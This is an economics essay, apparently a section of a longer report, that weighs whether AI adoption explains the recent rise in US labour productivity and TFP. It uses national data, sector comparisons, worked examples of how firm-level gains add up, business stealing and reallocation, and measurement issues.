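Growth in output per hour has picked up by 0.7 points since 2019, and TFP accounts for 0.4 of that. Most of the rest comes from capital per hour, which contributes 0.4 × (2.2 − 1.8), or about 0.2 points.

The latest quarterly figures are stronger, but single quarters are too noisy to be very useful. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier. Its November estimate of the same quarter's annual rate was 3.6 per cent. The revision of 1.3 percentage points is nearly twice the acceleration that needs explaining.

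Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, almost the same as the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. The recent pace is therefore fast only compared with the 2010s, and part of the puzzle is why growth was so slow in those years.

The timing does not fit AI well either, because TFP growth slowed as AI use spread. It was 1.6 per cent in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the St. Louis Fed. A revision to the national accounts in September 2026 added 0.2 points to growth in output per hour in both 2024 and 2025, so TFP growth was probably a little higher in those years, but it still slowed. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board (Carollo, Crane and colleagues) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably comes from causes that predate generative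 AI. They think growth may rise further as firms learn to use the technology and more data centres open.

Comparing sectors might tell us more, because AI use varies widely between them. Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group plots each sector's AI adoption rate in 2025 against the change in its contribution to productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. A sector's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of hours worked. The relationship is positive but weak enough that it could be chance. Retail is the main exception, with low AI use and a large acceleration, and the correlation more than doubles without it. Syverson is sceptical of dropping retail, which seems right, because with so few sectors a researcher can usually find one whose removal strengthens the correlation.

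The industry figures are just as mixed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), TFP added 0.3 percentage points a year more to output growth in 2019–2024 than in 2007–2019, and professional and technical services, which use a lot of AI, accounted for 0.2 points of that increase. But about half of the later period came before ChatGPT. Retail and farming led TFP growth in 2024. In 2025, TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, and wholesale trade led, according to the official summary carried by Targeted News Service in November 2026. None of these three leaders is among the sectors that use AI most.

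### Adding up the effects on firms

Suppose AI raises TFP by 2 per cent at firms that produce 20 per cent of the economy's value added and does nothing elsewhere. Aggregate TFP then rises by 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4 per cent.

The firm-level gain has to be weighted by adopters' share of value added, not their share of firms. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare the Census Bureau's adoption rate of about 17 per cent of firms with the consultancy McKinsey's 88 per cent, which comes from a sample that leans towards large corporations. A 2 per cent gain would add 0.3 per cent to aggregate TFP at the lower rate and 1.8 per cent at the higher one, but neither rate is the right weight. Allen's estimate that 78 per cent of American workers are at firms that use AI is probably closer to a share of output. But it counts everyone at a large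 company where only a few departments use AI, so a gain measured at firms that use it throughout shouldn't be multiplied by 78 per cent.

With that weight, the 0.5 per cent gain of the typical adopter in the section on task experiments would add about 0.4 per cent to aggregate TFP. That is 0.07 percentage points a year over the six years from 2019 to 2025, or about a sixth of the acceleration in TFP. This fits the Federal Reserve staff's judgement that the effect has been small so far.

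Larger estimates are harder to reconcile with the national figures. Acharya and colleagues found that firms gained about 8 per cent after installing AI software. If all of today's adopters had gained as much since the end of 2022, aggregate TFP would have risen by about 6 per cent, or 2 points a year. TFP growth from all causes averaged 1.3 points a year from 2023 to 2025. The estimate may be right for 518 patenting companies in the late 2010s, but it cannot be typical of firms that use AI now.

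#### Sales taken from rivals

An adopter's gain may be partly its rivals' loss, which economists call business stealing. In the example above, let total output be 100, so that adopters produce 20 and everyone else 80. Adopters now produce 20.4 with the same inputs, but half of the extra 0.4 is sales taken from rivals. The rivals' output falls to 79.8, and because they keep their staff and equipment, their TFP falls by 0.25 per cent. Aggregate TFP rises by only 0.2 per cent.

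Comparing adopters with the rivals they have harmed gives a gap of 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 points. Multiplying this by 20 per cent gives 0.45 per cent, more than twice the true aggregate gain. Acharya and colleagues found that non-adopters lost 0.7 per cent, which allows a rough correction. If AI caused that loss and adopters produce a fifth of output, the aggregate gain is 0.2 × 7.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.0 per cent. Multiplying the measured gap of 8.5 points by the same fifth would give 1.7 per cent.

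Whether to subtract the rivals' losses depends on who will use the estimate. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* is about what a company can gain relative to its competitors, and for an investor, customers won from a rival are worth as much as any others.

#### Reallocation

Business stealing has a more useful side if rivals eventually shed workers and equipment and the more productive firms take them on. Olley and Pakes devised a decomposition that separates this effect from improvements within firms:

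aggregate productivity = average of all firms + Σ (firm's share − average share) × (firm's productivity − average)

The sum, Σ, runs over all firms. It is large when the more productive firms are also the larger ones.

If two of ten equal-sized firms adopt AI and raise their productivity from 100 to 102, while the others stay at 100, average productivity rises to 100.4. The sum over firms of (market share − average share) × (productivity − average productivity) is zero, because all the firms are the same size. If the two adopters then grow from 20 to 30 per cent of the industry, each has 15 per cent and each of the others has 8.75 per cent. The unweighted average is still 100.4, but the sum is now 2 × 0.05 × 1.6 + 8 × (−0.0125) × (−0.4) = 0.2, so aggregate productivity is 100.6. The adopters' growth has added half as much to aggregate productivity as the AI gain itself.

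AI's effect on aggregate productivity can be much bigger if adopters were already more productive. Suppose they started at 120, against 100 for other firms, and AI raised them by 2 per cent to 122.4. If their share stayed at 20 per cent, aggregate productivity would rise by 0.5 points, from 104 to 104.5. Raising their share to 30 per cent would add another 2.2 points. Most of the gain would then come from the growth of more productive firms, which AI might have caused without making those firms much more productive. A TFP regression does not capture the gain from this growth, because it measures each firm's output relative to its own inputs.

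These figures are an upper limit. An extra worker may add no more at a highly productive firm than elsewhere if that firm has already grown as large as its market allows. In the competitive economy that Hulten's theorem assumes, the reallocation gain would be zero. Olley and Pakes found that reallocation drove productivity growth in American telecommunications, but that was after deregulation, and some firms had been kept at the wrong size for years before it. The reallocation gains from AI may be smaller in markets that already work well.

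### Why the two levels can disagree

A firm-level study and the national accounts can give different answers when neither contains a mistake, because they measure different things.

Prices cause some of the difference between the two estimates. In the earlier comparison, revenue productivity rose at the firm that used AI to raise its prices and stayed flat at the firm that used it to cut costs and passed the saving on to customers. National statistics show the opposite, because the price rise goes into the industry's price index and cancels out, while the price cut lowers the index and appears as higher real output. Firm panels can therefore overstate or understate AI's contribution, depending on which kind of firm is more common.

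Statisticians also have trouble pricing software. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. If the price index counts a quality improvement as a price increase, measured real output will be too low. National accountants value software that companies write for their own use at its production cost. If AI halves that cost, recorded investment can fall even though firms get the same software, unless the price index falls as well.

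Trade in AI divides the gains between countries. When a German factory rents AI from an American company, the payment is an import, which reduces German GDP. German TFP rises only to the extent that the factory's gains exceed this payment, and the seller's profit adds to American GDP. Adding up users' gains in one country therefore misses part of the total.

Building data centres adds to GDP straight away, because investment is part of output, even if no firm that uses AI has become more productive. Much of the equipment may be imported, though, and imports don't count towards GDP. If a data centre costs $100 million and $60 million of that goes on foreign chips, GDP rises by $40 million. Once the data centre is finished, the servers enter the capital stock, and statisticians assume that they add as much to output each year as they cost to own. If a country installs servers worth 1 per cent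 of GDP that cost 30 per cent of their price a year to own, and the servers stand idle, measured TFP falls by about 0.3 per cent.

The newest TFP figures are less reliable than the older ones because, for the latest year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses 6 broad types of capital instead of its usual 90. Grouping short-lived servers with longer-lived machines probably understates growth in capital input, and so overstates TFP.

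Intangible capital produces the J-curve at both the firm and national levels, but not to the same degree, because national accountants already count research and software as investment. The extra research spending that lowers measured TFP at the adopters Acharya and colleagues study therefore adds to output in the national figures.

Finally, a real effect can be too small to detect. Annual TFP growth ranged from −1.1 to 3.9 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Even if its standard deviation were only 1 percentage point and each year's growth were independent of the last, a researcher would need 34 years of data before AI and 34 after it to reliably detect the increase of 0.68 points a year that Aghion and Bunel forecast. Detecting Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take more than 3,000 years of data on each side.
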